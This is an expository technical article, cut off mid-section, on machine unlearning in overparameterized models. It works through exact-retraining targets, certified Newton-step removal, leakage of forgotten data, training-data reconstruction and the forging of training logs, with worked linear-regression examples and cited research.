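# What an unlearned model should be when many models fit the retained data equally well

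## Background: forgetting, retraining and models with more parameters than data

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects a chosen part of its training data. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term in 2015. A developer trains a model on a dataset D and obtains a parameter vector θ*, the original model. Later, the developer is asked to remove some of the examples. These form the forget set D_f, and the rest form the retain set D_r. An unlearning algorithm modifies θ* to produce a new parameter vector that should be free of the influence of D_f.

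Many such requests have a legal basis. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the ‘right to be forgotten’, obliges an organisation that controls personal data to erase it on request where one of several grounds applies. It is less clear whether deleting a row from a database is enough once a model has learned from that row. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, cite an order in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its users' data and the models and algorithms derived from it. Developers also have their own reasons to make a model forget, such as mislabelled and biased examples that damage it, which Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) mention in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*.

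The safest response is to discard θ* and run the original training procedure again on D_r alone. The retrained model has never been trained on D_f, so most of the field uses it as the standard for success. But retraining is expensive. Sekhari and colleagues say modern models take weeks to train and cost millions, and a developer who plans to retrain must store the whole dataset. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) calls retraining a large model "often very expensive or even impossible". *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the word "unlearning", observes that most work therefore aims for a model that is approximately indistinguishable from the retrained one.

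A retrained model may still classify some of the forgotten examples correctly. If D_f contains one photograph of a cat and D_r contains thousands of others, the retrained model will probably recognise the cat in the removed photograph. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) stresses that unlearning, as usually defined, removes only the effects of training on D_f and leaves whatever the model could have learned from D_r alone.

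### What it means to be close to a retrained model

Training a neural network involves chance. The random seed fixes the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data end at slightly different parameters. "The retrained model" is therefore a probability distribution over parameter vectors, and an unlearning algorithm, which may add randomness of its own, produces a second distribution. The standard definition compares the two. Write A for the training algorithm and U for the unlearning algorithm. In the form that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work by Seth Neel and others, U achieves (ε,δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, every forget set D_f and every set S of possible parameter vectors,

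Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D_r) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(D_r) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D) ∈ S] + δ

Pr is the probability over the random choices of the algorithms. The set S is any property that an observer could check, such as "the third parameter is above 0.7". The parameter ε ≥ 0 limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. When both are zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001, and 20% of retrained models have some property, then between about 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models have it too.

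Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, interpret definitions of this kind as limits on how well a statistical test can work. An observer receives one parameter vector and has to decide whether it came from retraining or from unlearning. With the numbers above, an observer who wrongly flags 5% of retrained models can catch at most about 5.5% of the unlearned ones, compared with 5% by random guessing.

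Unlearned parameters can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal that a deleted example was in the data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a linear regression in which each example has a non-zero value only in its own input coordinate. When training starts from zero, a coordinate gets a non-zero weight exactly when its example is in the data. If an unlearning method shrinks a deleted example's weight to 0.001, the result is very close to the retrained value of zero, but anyone who sees the weight can tell that the example was there. Noise is needed to hide the difference, so the definition is stated in terms of distributions.

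The definition takes its form from differential privacy, a standard for training algorithms whose output hardly depends on any single example. A model trained under a strong enough version of it needs no unlearning step, though Guo and colleagues note that most such models lose a lot of accuracy.

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε. In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) constructed an algorithm that satisfies the definition but, when ε is much larger than the number of parameters, returns with high probability a point close to the best fit to all of D. The definition permits this because the algorithm's reference run on D_r also has a small probability of returning a point anywhere in a region wide enough to contain that one. They also proved that, for ε up to roughly the number of parameters, no algorithm can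 beat the accuracy of retraining by more than a factor that depends on the shape of the loss. A certificate with a very large ε can therefore be formally valid but provide little assurance of forgetting.

Versions of the definition differ in detail, but all use a model trained on D_r as the reference. Sekhari and colleagues compare the output of U with its output when given a model trained on D_r and an empty deletion request. Both outputs then include any noise that U adds, and the training itself need not be random.

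### The setting with only one answer

For a long time theorists studied losses with a single best fit, so they could say exactly which model unlearning should produce. A loss is strongly convex with constant μ > 0 if it curves upward in every direction at least as sharply as the bowl (μ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. Such a loss has only one minimiser, because if two points shared the lowest value, the point midway between them would have a lower value still. The unlearning target θ_r, meaning the model that a perfect unlearning procedure would return, is therefore a single point in parameter space. Any method that minimises the loss on the retained data D_r reaches that point, wherever it starts.

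The simplest case, which Sekhari and colleagues use as an example, is an average. The number θ that minimises the sum of squared distances to the data points 2, 4, 6 and 12 is their mean, 6. To forget the 12, a developer can multiply the old mean by four, subtract 12 and divide by three, without looking at the other points again. The result is 4, exactly what retraining on 2, 4 and 6 would give.

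Other strongly convex losses allow an approximate version of the same shortcut. Let L_r and L_f be the summed losses on D_r and D_f, with any penalty term split between them. At θ* the slope of the total loss is zero, so the gradients of the two parts cancel: ∇L_r(θ*) = −∇L_f(θ*). Newton's method replaces L_r near θ* with a quadratic function that has the same slope and curvature, and then jumps to the lowest point of that quadratic:

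θ_new = θ* − H⁻¹∇L_r(θ*) = θ* + H⁻¹∇L_f(θ*)

Here H is the Hessian of L_r at θ*, the matrix of its second derivatives. The update moves the parameters in a direction that increases the loss on the forgotten examples, and the curvature of the retained loss determines how far. Statisticians call the term H⁻¹∇L_f(θ*) an influence function, because it estimates how much the removed examples influenced the fit. For squared error, the quadratic approximation is the loss itself, so one step is exact. In the example of the mean, H is 6 and ∇L_f(θ*) is 2 × (6 − 12) = −12, so the update moves the estimate from 6 to 6 + (−12)/6 = 4.

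Guo and colleagues built a removal method for linear classifiers on this step. They add a penalty of (λn/2)‖θ‖² to the loss on n examples, which makes the minimiser "uniquely determined", and they bound the gradient that remains after the step. For one removed example the bound is 4γC²/(λ²(n−1)), where C limits the gradient of any example's loss and γ limits how fast its second derivative changes. Sekhari and colleagues bound the distance to the target directly. For m removed examples out of n, it is at most 2MG²m²/(λ³n²), where λ is now the strong-convexity constant, G limits the gradient of each example's loss and M limits how fast its second derivative changes. This bound is proportional to the square of the fraction removed, which is one ten-thousandth when 1% of the data is removed.

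Random noise then hides the error. If the updated vector lies within a distance Δ of the target, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε to every parameter is enough, provided that the retrained model also receives noise from the same distribution. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation is about 48 times Δ, which is why so much of this literature is about making Δ small. The method also assumes that there is a single target from which to measure Δ.

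Recent theory still relies on that point. In *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) drop convexity from one of their main theorems but still assume a unique minimiser, which they call the "anchor point" of the proof. (The error that Regehr and colleagues later found in the paper concerns its accuracy analysis.) Regehr and colleagues assume strong convexity and call their assumptions "standard in the theoretical study of unlearning". Doikov and Koloskova get uniqueness from the penalty term. In the strongly convex case, they show that θ* and θ_r are at most γπ/μ apart, where γ is now the share of the data to be removed, π measures how badly θ_r predicts the removed examples, and μ is the curvature that the penalty adds.

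Work on long series of deletion requests also relies on strong convexity to guarantee a single target. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses gradient steps that each shrink the distance to the minimiser by a factor of 1 − ηm, where η is the step size and m is the strong-convexity constant. Shang, Zou and colleagues proved in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) that one to three Newton steps per deletion suffice, depending on how strict the certificate is and whether the developer may keep an unpublished copy of the model. Their result covers models whose parameter count grows in proportion to the number of examples, but a strongly convex penalty still ensures that these models have only one minimiser.

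All these guarantees weaken as the curvature shrinks. The error bound of Sekhari and colleagues is proportional to 1/λ³, where λ is the curvature constant, so it is infinite at zero curvature. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) uses this dependence by measuring the curvature on the retain set instead of assuming the worst case. If the measured curvature is twice the worst-case value, one Newton step needs an eighth of the noise.

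That restricts what the theory covers. Pandey and colleagues point out that Guo, Sekhari, Allouah and their respective co-authors implicitly assume far fewer parameters than examples. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, reports that most unlearning theory concerns low-dimensional settings and convex training objectives. A footnote in *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of methods with guarantees. In *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, Guo and Cao (2026) describe a common repair for neural networks, which is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to H before inverting it. A large enough multiple makes the Newton step well defined and numerically stable, but the loss on D_r still has as many minimisers as before.

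### When many models fit

A model is overparameterized when it has so many parameters that many different parameter vectors fit the training data exactly. One equation in two unknowns is enough to show the situation. Let the retain set hold a single example with input (1, 2) and label 5, and let the model predict θ₁ + 2θ₂. It fits the example whenever

θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5

The vectors (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3) all satisfy the equation, as does every other point on the line through them. Each of these models interpolates the data, meaning it fits every training example exactly. They all have zero loss, so they are all retain-only minimisers, and the loss gives no basis for choosing between them.

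The solutions differ by multiples of (2, −1), the direction in which the prediction for the retained input does not change. In general, let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, each with d entries, and let y be the vector of labels. The null space of X is the set of vectors v with Xv = 0. If θ interpolates the data, so does θ + v for every such v. With more parameters than examples, the null space contains nonzero vectors, so the loss is flat in some directions. The loss is still convex but no longer strongly convex, and its Hessian has no inverse, so the Newton update of the previous section is undefined as written.

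The minimum-norm interpolator is the exactly fitting model with the shortest parameter vector. In the example it is (1, 2), with length √5 ≈ 2.24, against 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). It is also the only solution that is a multiple of the input (1, 2). In general, the minimum-norm interpolator is the only solution in the span of the training inputs, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them. Every other solution adds a non-zero null-space vector v to it. Since v is at right angles to all the inputs, adding it increases the squared length by ‖v‖², by Pythagoras' theorem.

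Gradient descent finds this solution without any instruction to look for short vectors. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gives the argument. For squared loss on one example, ½(xᵀθ − y)², the gradient is (xᵀθ − y)x, the prediction error times the input, so every step adds some multiple of a training input to θ. If training starts from θ = 0, the parameters remain a weighted sum of training inputs throughout, θ = Xᵀα for some vector of weights α. If training also reaches an exact fit, then Xθ = y, and together the two facts give

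XXᵀα = y

When no training input is a weighted sum of the others, this equation has exactly one solution, and the resulting θ is the minimum-norm interpolator. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states the same conclusion for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example or a small batch at each step.

In the small example, for instance, suppose training starts at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1. The prediction is 0 and the error is −5, so the first step moves to (0.5, 1). The prediction is now 2.5, and the second step moves to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the error and stays on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), so the sequence converges to (1, 2).

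A training algorithm's implicit bias is this tendency to end at one particular fitting model, though nothing in the loss requires it. Which model it reaches depends on the starting point. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) states the precise condition that the initial parameters must have no component in the null space. Gradient descent never changes such a component, so it remains after training. A run that begins at (2, −1) instead of (0, 0) converges to (3, 1), which fits just as well.

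An explicit penalty can also select a single model. Adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the squared loss makes it strongly convex however many parameters there are, and as λ shrinks towards zero, the unique minimiser approaches the minimum-norm interpolator. The regularised theory of the previous section therefore has a single target in overparameterized models only because of the penalty, and a different penalty would generally give a different target.

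A solution with a smaller norm is not always more accurate. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports a minimum-norm solution on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits with a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. With a different representation of the input images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%.

Neural networks have the same freedom on a far larger scale. The experiments in that paper include Inception, an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The network fit every training label, even when the labels were random. With the true labels, four versions that differed only in whether they used random cropping and a penalty on the weights all reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 85.75% to 89.31%. Models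 that make the same predictions on all the training data can therefore make different predictions on other data, which includes the examples in D_f after a deletion request.

The original model is among the candidates. Suppose that D contained a second example in the two-parameter problem, with input (1, 0) and label 3. The only exact fit to both examples is θ* = (3, 1). If the developer must then forget the second example, θ* still fits the retained one perfectly, but its first entry is the label to be forgotten. Retraining from zero would instead give (1, 2).

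A definition of success must therefore require more than a good fit to D_r. Block and colleagues propose the fitting model that is simplest by some chosen measure, such as the length of its parameter vector. The older reference is the model, or distribution of models, that the original training procedure would have produced on D_r. For linear regression with gradient descent from zero, and length as the measure, both definitions give the same vector. For a neural network, they are not guaranteed to agree in general, so a developer has to decide which of the many models that fit the retained data counts as having forgotten the rest.

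## Proofs that fitting the retained data is not the same as forgetting

Block and colleagues prove, for linear regression, that a model can fit the retained data perfectly and still reveal something about the forgotten data. They assume more parameters than examples, that no input is a weighted sum of the others, and that gradient descent starts from zero. The original model θ* fits all the training data D, so it also minimises the loss on the retained data D_r. But gradient descent from zero ends in the span of the training inputs, so θ* lies in the span of all the inputs in D, including the forgotten ones, while a model trained on D_r alone lies in the smaller span of the retained inputs.

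Block and colleagues show that θ* = θ_r + z, where θ_r is the model that gradient descent from zero reaches on D_r, and z, the gap between the two models, is a vector at right angles to every retained input. Anyone who knows D_r and the training method can compute θ_r and subtract it from θ* to obtain z.

### A worked example

Let the retained input be (1, 0, 0) with label 1, and the forgotten input (1, 2, 0) with label 3. Every vector of the form (1, s, t) fits the retained point. Gradient descent from zero on both points ends at a weighted sum of the two inputs, so its third entry is zero, and the labels require θ₁ = 1 and θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 3. The original model is therefore θ* = (1, 1, 0). Training on the retained point alone gives θ_r = (1, 0, 0), so z = (0, 1, 0).

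An observer who knows the retained point and the training method expects (1, 0, 0) but sees (1, 1, 0), so D must have contained at least one other example. If only one example is missing, its input has the form (p, q, 0) with q not equal to zero. The observer now knows in which direction the forgotten input lies outside the span of the retained input.

The observer cannot work out the input's length or even the sign of q, because every input (p, q, 0) with label p + q produces the same θ*, including (5, −4, 0) with label 1. With outside knowledge, however, the observer can recover the whole record. If the first entry is always 1, as it is when a model includes a constant term, and the observer learns from elsewhere that the label was 3, then q must be 2.

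The observer can also use the model for a membership test, which checks whether a particular record was in the training data. Suppose the observer holds the record (1, 2, 0) with label 3. The original model predicts exactly 3, and the retrained model predicts 1. When labels can take any real value, an exact match is strong evidence but not proof, since (5, −4, 0) with label 1 would also match. The direction of z can also rule out candidates. For (1, 1, 1) with label 2, θ* again predicts the label exactly, but this record cannot be the only missing one, because training on it would have made the third entry of θ* non-zero.

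The table shows where gradient descent from zero ends when the training data are the retained point and one other example.

| Forgotten input | Label | θ* | z = θ* − θ_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | 3 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (5, −4, 0) | 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 2 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

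In the last two rows θ* equals the retrained model, so Block and colleagues' claim that θ* "necessarily leaks information" about the forgotten samples is slightly too strong. The vector z is zero exactly when the retrained model already predicts every forgotten label correctly. Then θ_r fits all of D and lies in the span of D's inputs, and only one vector, θ*, does both. This happens when the forgotten input lies in the retained span and its label agrees with the retained fit, as with (2, 0, 0) and label 2. It also happens when the forgotten input lies outside the span but has the label the retrained model would have given it.

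If the forgotten input lies in the span of the retained inputs and its label disagrees with the retained data, no model fits D exactly. For example, if the input (1, 0, 0) appears twice, with labels 1 and 3, least squares gives the weights (2, 0, 0). That model misfits the retained point, so it does not minimise the loss on the retained data, and the problem does not arise.

The amount disclosed also depends on how many examples are forgotten. With k forgotten examples, z is still a single vector, a weighted sum of the parts of the k inputs that lie outside the retained span. A person's record is therefore more exposed when it is the only one forgotten than when it is one of a thousand.

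### Recovering training examples from neural networks

In a linear model, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters is the input itself. In a neural network the gradients of the output take over the role of the inputs, and they too can reveal training data. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, built an attack on this fact. They used theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about networks that sort inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The theorems cover networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, provided that the network has no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer. Once training with logistic loss has classified every example correctly, the direction of the parameter vector converges to one that satisfies a stationarity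 condition:

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

Here Φ(θ; x) is the network's output for input x, and the weights λᵢ are zero or positive. For a linear model ∇Φ is x, so the condition again places θ in the span of the training inputs. The weight λᵢ is zero unless example i is on the margin, meaning no other example has an output closer to zero.

Haim and colleagues treated this condition as a system of equations in which they knew θ and had to find the examples. They started from random images and adjusted both the images and the weights until the two sides nearly matched. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, learned to separate animals from vehicles on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Each of its roughly 4.1 million parameters supplies one equation, while the 500 images contain about 1.5 million unknown pixel values. The attack recovered dozens of recognisable training images from this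 network, and dozens more from a similar one trained on 500 handwritten digits. The two networks were still useful classifiers, with accuracies of 77.6% and 88.0% on new images.

The attack can recover only examples on the margin, since the others have weight zero in the equation. If every forgotten example was off the margin, θ* satisfies the same condition with D_r alone. This resembles the case z = 0 in the linear model, except that retraining a neural network might still lead to a different solution.

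*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the attack to more than two classes, to training with a penalty on the weights and to other loss functions. But according to *ImpMIA* (2025), such reconstructions had worked only on training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly on simple fully connected networks. More parameters seem to make the attack easier. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026), the quality of the images recovered from a training set of 100 examples improves as the network gets wider. The paper also cites a theoretical result for random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer: approximate reconstruction becomes possible once the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples times the size of each.

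Researchers disagree about how much the stationarity condition reveals by itself. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that infinitely many other datasets can satisfy the condition equally well. For example, an attacker can replace a training example x with two points, x + v and x − v, each with half the weight. In a two-layer ReLU network, the gradient is a linear function of the input plus a constant as long as the same neurons stay active, so the terms for the two new points add up to the original term. If the training inputs do not span the whole input space, the false examples can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

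Their experiments agree with the proof. They trained a network on 500 random points from a sphere of radius 1 and started the attack from spheres of different sizes. All runs matched the stationarity condition about equally well, but the recovered points were further from the true ones when the starting radius was further from 1. In another test, they shifted every pixel of the CIFAR images by a constant that the attacker did not know. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 it failed completely.

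Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, give conditions under which the equations do determine the training data uniquely for two-layer networks with polynomial activations. The two results are compatible because splitting an example relies on the gradient being linear in the input between kinks, which is true of ReLU networks but not of networks with polynomial activations of degree two or more.

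Refael and colleagues assume an attacker who has no training examples and doesn't know how many there were, which is unusually little knowledge for unlearning. Someone checking an unlearned model may know all of D_r and may have a particular record in mind. *ImpMIA* describes an attack for that situation. The attack takes a pool of candidate records and picks out those whose gradients best satisfy the stationarity condition. This is a neural-network version of checking whether θ* predicts exactly 3.

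### Why loss gradients cannot repair the original model

If θ* is unacceptable, a natural remedy is to adjust it with gradients of the loss. Block and colleagues define a broad class of such methods. Let J be the average loss on a dataset. A loss-gradient method returns

θ_new = θ* − P_r ∇J(θ*; D_r) + P_f ∇J(θ*; D_f) + ξ

where P_r and P_f are positive semi-definite matrices, which can stretch or shrink a gradient without reversing it, and ξ is random noise with mean zero. The class includes one step of gradient ascent on D_f, one step of ordinary training on D_r, and mixtures of the two. It also includes the Newton step from the strongly convex theory when its matrix H has an inverse, or when the developer adds a multiple of the identity to give it one.

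They prove that if θ* interpolates D and each example's loss is lowest at an exact fit, every method in the class returns θ* + ξ. At θ* each example's loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. The gradients on D_r and D_f are averages of these per-example gradients, so they are zero too. Multiplying them by a matrix still gives zero, so the method adds only the noise ξ to θ*. In the worked example, the squared loss on the forgotten point has gradient 2(θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 3)·(1, 2, 0), which is zero at (1, 1, 0) because 1 + 2 − 3 = 0.

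Adding noise alone works poorly. In the example, the distance between θ* and θ_r is 1. By the formula from the strongly convex theory, hiding that distance with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 48 on every parameter. The prediction for the retained point, which should be 1, would then typically be off by dozens.

The theorem covers a single step, but taking more steps does not help much. Without noise, every later step starts from θ* again and stays there. With noise, the later gradients are no longer zero, but they do not reliably point towards the retrained model. Gradient descent on the retained point changes only the first entry of θ, and the leak is in the second. Gradient ascent on the forgotten point increases the small error that the noise created. With loss ½(xᵀθ − y)² and a step size of 0.1, this error grows by half at each step and keeps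 its sign. The prediction for (1, 2, 0) therefore moves further and further from 3, up or down depending on the noise, and nothing makes it stop at the retrained model's prediction of 1.

The theorem has two practical limits. It requires an exact minimum, which logistic loss never reaches at finite parameters, so gradient ascent can still work with that loss. It also covers only the loss on the data, without any penalty on the parameters. Suppose the developer trained with a small penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² and includes it in the Newton step on the retained loss. The retained data loss is the same at θ* and θ_r, but the penalty favors θ_r because it is the shorter vector. Near (1, 1, 0), the slope along the second axis is then about λ and the curvature is exactly λ, so the Newton step along that axis is about −1. This takes the model almost exactly to (1, 0, 0), however small λ is.

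### The same parameters from different data

The leakage proof infers something about the data from a parameter vector. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that such inferences have no firm basis, because different datasets can lead to the same parameters. In the worked example, gradient descent from zero on (1, 0, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1, 0) with label 1 also ends at (1, 1, 0). A developer who holds this other record could claim that the model was never trained on (1, 2, 0), and no one could disprove the claim from the vector alone.

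Thudi and colleagues turn this into a general method, which they call forging. Suppose a developer keeps a training log that lists the parameters before each step and the minibatch used, which is the small group of examples whose average gradient determined the step. An auditor can repeat each step and accept the log if every recomputed parameter vector is within some tolerance τ of the recorded one. To forge the log, the developer keeps all the recorded parameters but replaces each minibatch containing the example to be forgotten with one that omits it and has almost the same average gradient. The forged log then describes a training run without that example, ending at the unchanged θ*.

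Suitable replacements exist because the average updates from large batches are usually close to one another. Let σ² be the total variance of the update that a single random example produces. The average update over a batch of b examples has variance σ²/b, so by Chebyshev's inequality it differs from the mean by τ or more with probability at most σ²/(bτ²). If σ² = 1, τ = 0.1 and b = 10,000, that probability is at most 1%. The updates from two independently drawn batches are then within 0.2 of each other with probability at least 98%.

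A whole log is harder to forge than one step, since every step must pass. With the same σ² and τ and plenty of replacement batches, guaranteeing a 99% chance of forging a 1,000-step log takes batches of about ten million examples. The theorem of Thudi and colleagues therefore assumes that the developer can choose any batch size and draw unlimited new data. Under those conditions, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger finite one that can be forged from a completely separate dataset.

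Their experiments needed far less. They trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on the MNIST digits and selected training steps whose batch contained a particular image. For each step, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the recomputed parameters differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴.

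Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level". A developer can show that they ran a particular procedure if outsiders can inspect it, but they cannot prove from the resulting parameters that an example was absent from training. So a definition fails if it accepts a model just because some run on D_r could have produced it. This is less of a problem for the (ε,δ) definition, which compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could also make the distributions match by choosing forged batches with the right frequencies. But that changes how training selects its batches, and the (ε,δ) definition holds the training algorithm fixed. An auditor who receives only one model still cannot check whether the definition is met, because they cannot see the distribution the model came from.

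### How well forging works

Later work disputes whether anyone can forge a log without being caught. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) required a forged update to equal the recorded one exactly. They found conditions, quick to check on a recorded step, under which no other batch from the available data can produce the same update. Every step they sampled met these conditions, including steps that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. They attribute the contradiction to a difference in definitions, since Thudi and colleagues allow a small error at each step. In their experiments, such errors grew during training and led to visibly different final models.

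However, an auditor cannot always insist on zero error, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured these rounding differences on four small networks. With 32-bit arithmetic, the largest was about 10⁻⁶. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest rounding difference. Replacing a single example worked better but unreliably, with errors from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the rounding differences. Some forgeries came close to rounding error, but only in a low-precision number format called bfloat16.

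The hardest examples to replace were those that the network still predicted badly, which is typical of early training. Once the network fits an example well, the example's gradient nearly vanishes, and almost any other well-fitted example can replace it. By the end of training, the forgotten example contributes almost nothing to the updates, and the evidence that it was used is in the earlier steps.

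Suliman and colleagues also studied exact forging with data from outside the training set. They proved that in a fully connected network, no two different examples with ordinary class labels have the same gradient, so a batch of one cannot be exactly forged. For larger batches, let d be the number of input values, b the batch size and d₁ the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. If db > d₁(d + b), infinitely many altered batches give exactly the same gradient. They built such a batch from 32 digit images for a network with eight hidden neurons. However, the altered images need not have valid pixel values, and they conjecture that finding valid ones may be computationally infeasible. The inequality also holds only if d₁ is smaller than b, so the result does not cover networks whose first layer is wider than the batch, which is common in overparameterized models.

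Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare forging examples are. Under mild conditions, the volume of the set of inputs whose gradient is within τ of a given one shrinks like τ^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of input values and r depends on the model and is 2 for linear regression. With d = 784 and τ = 0.01, that is 10⁻⁷⁸², up to a constant factor. A random draw will practically never find such a point, so a forger has to construct one, and they expect constructed data to look unusual enough for a statistical test to notice. They acknowledge that forging examples are rare rather than impossible. The result also has little bearing on the large batches on which Thudi and colleagues rely, where ordinary data can produce average gradients that are close together.

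In the linear model, if a developer forges a log using only retained data, every recomputed step stays within the span of the retained inputs, while the recorded steps together moved by z perpendicular to that span. The forging errors must therefore add up to at least the length of z, so in a log of T steps at least one error is ‖z‖/T or larger. In the worked example with 10,000 steps, that is 0.0001. An auditor with a stricter tolerance would catch the forgery, but one with a looser tolerance might accept every error, even though together the errors make up the whole leak. In either case the auditor needs the log and the starting point as well as the final vector.

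### Leakage as a property of the procedure

What a model reveals about the forgotten example depends on where training started, even when everyone is honest. Suppose training begins at (0, 1, 0) instead of zero. Gradient descent on the retained point changes only the first entry, so retraining on that point alone ends at (1, 1, 0). This same vector revealed the forgotten example when training began at zero, but an observer who knows the new starting point learns nothing about that example from it.

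What an observer can learn about D_f from the vector (1, 0, 0) also depends on how the developer produced it. The observer learns nothing if the developer always retrains from zero, but if the developer ignores deletion requests and publishes θ*, the observer learns that every forgotten label agreed with the retrained model's prediction.

Leakage is therefore a property of the map from data to model, not of any single parameter vector. A procedure leaks nothing about D_f if, for a fixed D_r, the distribution of its output does not depend on D_f. The (ε,δ) definition requires this approximately, because the output distribution for every possible forget set must be close to that of models trained on D_r.

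This requirement rules out publishing θ* unchanged but does not determine what to publish instead. A procedure could return the model (1, 7, 0) whenever the retained data were the single point (1, 0, 0) with label 1. That model would fit the point exactly and leak nothing, but it would predict 15 for the input (1, 2, 0), for which the retrained model predicts 1.

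## Theory of the first candidate: the simplest model that fits the retained data

The model (1, 7, 0) fits the retained point (1, 0, 0) with label 1, but the 7 contributes nothing to the fit. Block and colleagues exclude such models by choosing the simplest model that fits. Their definition has two levels. The inner level collects every parameter vector with the smallest possible loss J on D_r. The outer level then picks the one with the smallest value of R, a complexity measure such as the length of the vector:

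θ_r ∈ argmin_θ R(θ) subject to θ ∈ argmin_θ′ J(θ′; D_r)

Here argmin means the set of vectors that minimize a function. In the running example, the inner level's solutions are all vectors of the form (1, s, t). If R is the length, it equals √(1 + s² + t²), which is smallest when s and t are both zero, so the target is (1, 0, 0). Its length is 1, compared with 1.41 for the original model (1, 1, 0) and 7.07 for (1, 7, 0).

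The target depends only on D_r if R has a single minimiser among the models that fit and the developer chose R without using D_f. The inner set depends only on D_r, and a fixed R with a unique minimiser always picks the same vector from it. Two developers with the same R and D_r but different forget sets therefore get the same model, and an observer who knows D_r learns nothing new from it. In the slides for their conference talk, Block and colleagues add the qualifier "for suitable R" to the claim that the solution reflects only D_r.

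For linear models, the length satisfies the uniqueness condition because every other model that fits the retained data is longer than the minimum-norm interpolator. In neural networks, several models that fit the data can share the smallest length.

The inner set must also contain at least one model. With logistic loss on separable data, no finite parameters minimize the loss, so the inner set is empty and the definition gives no target. A developer could fix this by changing the inner condition, for example by admitting every model that classifies each retained example correctly by a fixed margin.

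### Linear models

For a linear model with R equal to the length, Block and colleagues prove that the target is the projection of θ* onto the span of the retained inputs, which is the point in that span closest to θ*.

To see why, split θ* into two parts, θ* = p + q, where p lies in the span of the retained inputs and q is at right angles to it. Removing q changes no retained prediction, so p fits D_r as well as θ* does. Since p also lies in the span of the retained inputs, it is the minimum-norm interpolator of D_r. If X_r is the matrix whose rows are the retained inputs, and none of these is a weighted sum of the others, then

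θ_r = X_rᵀ(X_r X_rᵀ)⁻¹ X_r θ*

In the running example, X_r has the single row (1, 0, 0) and θ* is (1, 1, 0). Projecting θ* onto the span of that row keeps (1, 0, 0) and removes the orthogonal part (0, 1, 0), which is the gap z that revealed the forgotten example in the leakage proof.

The original model does not have to be the shortest fit to D. If training had ended at (1, 1, 7), which also fits both points, the projection would still give (1, 0, 0).

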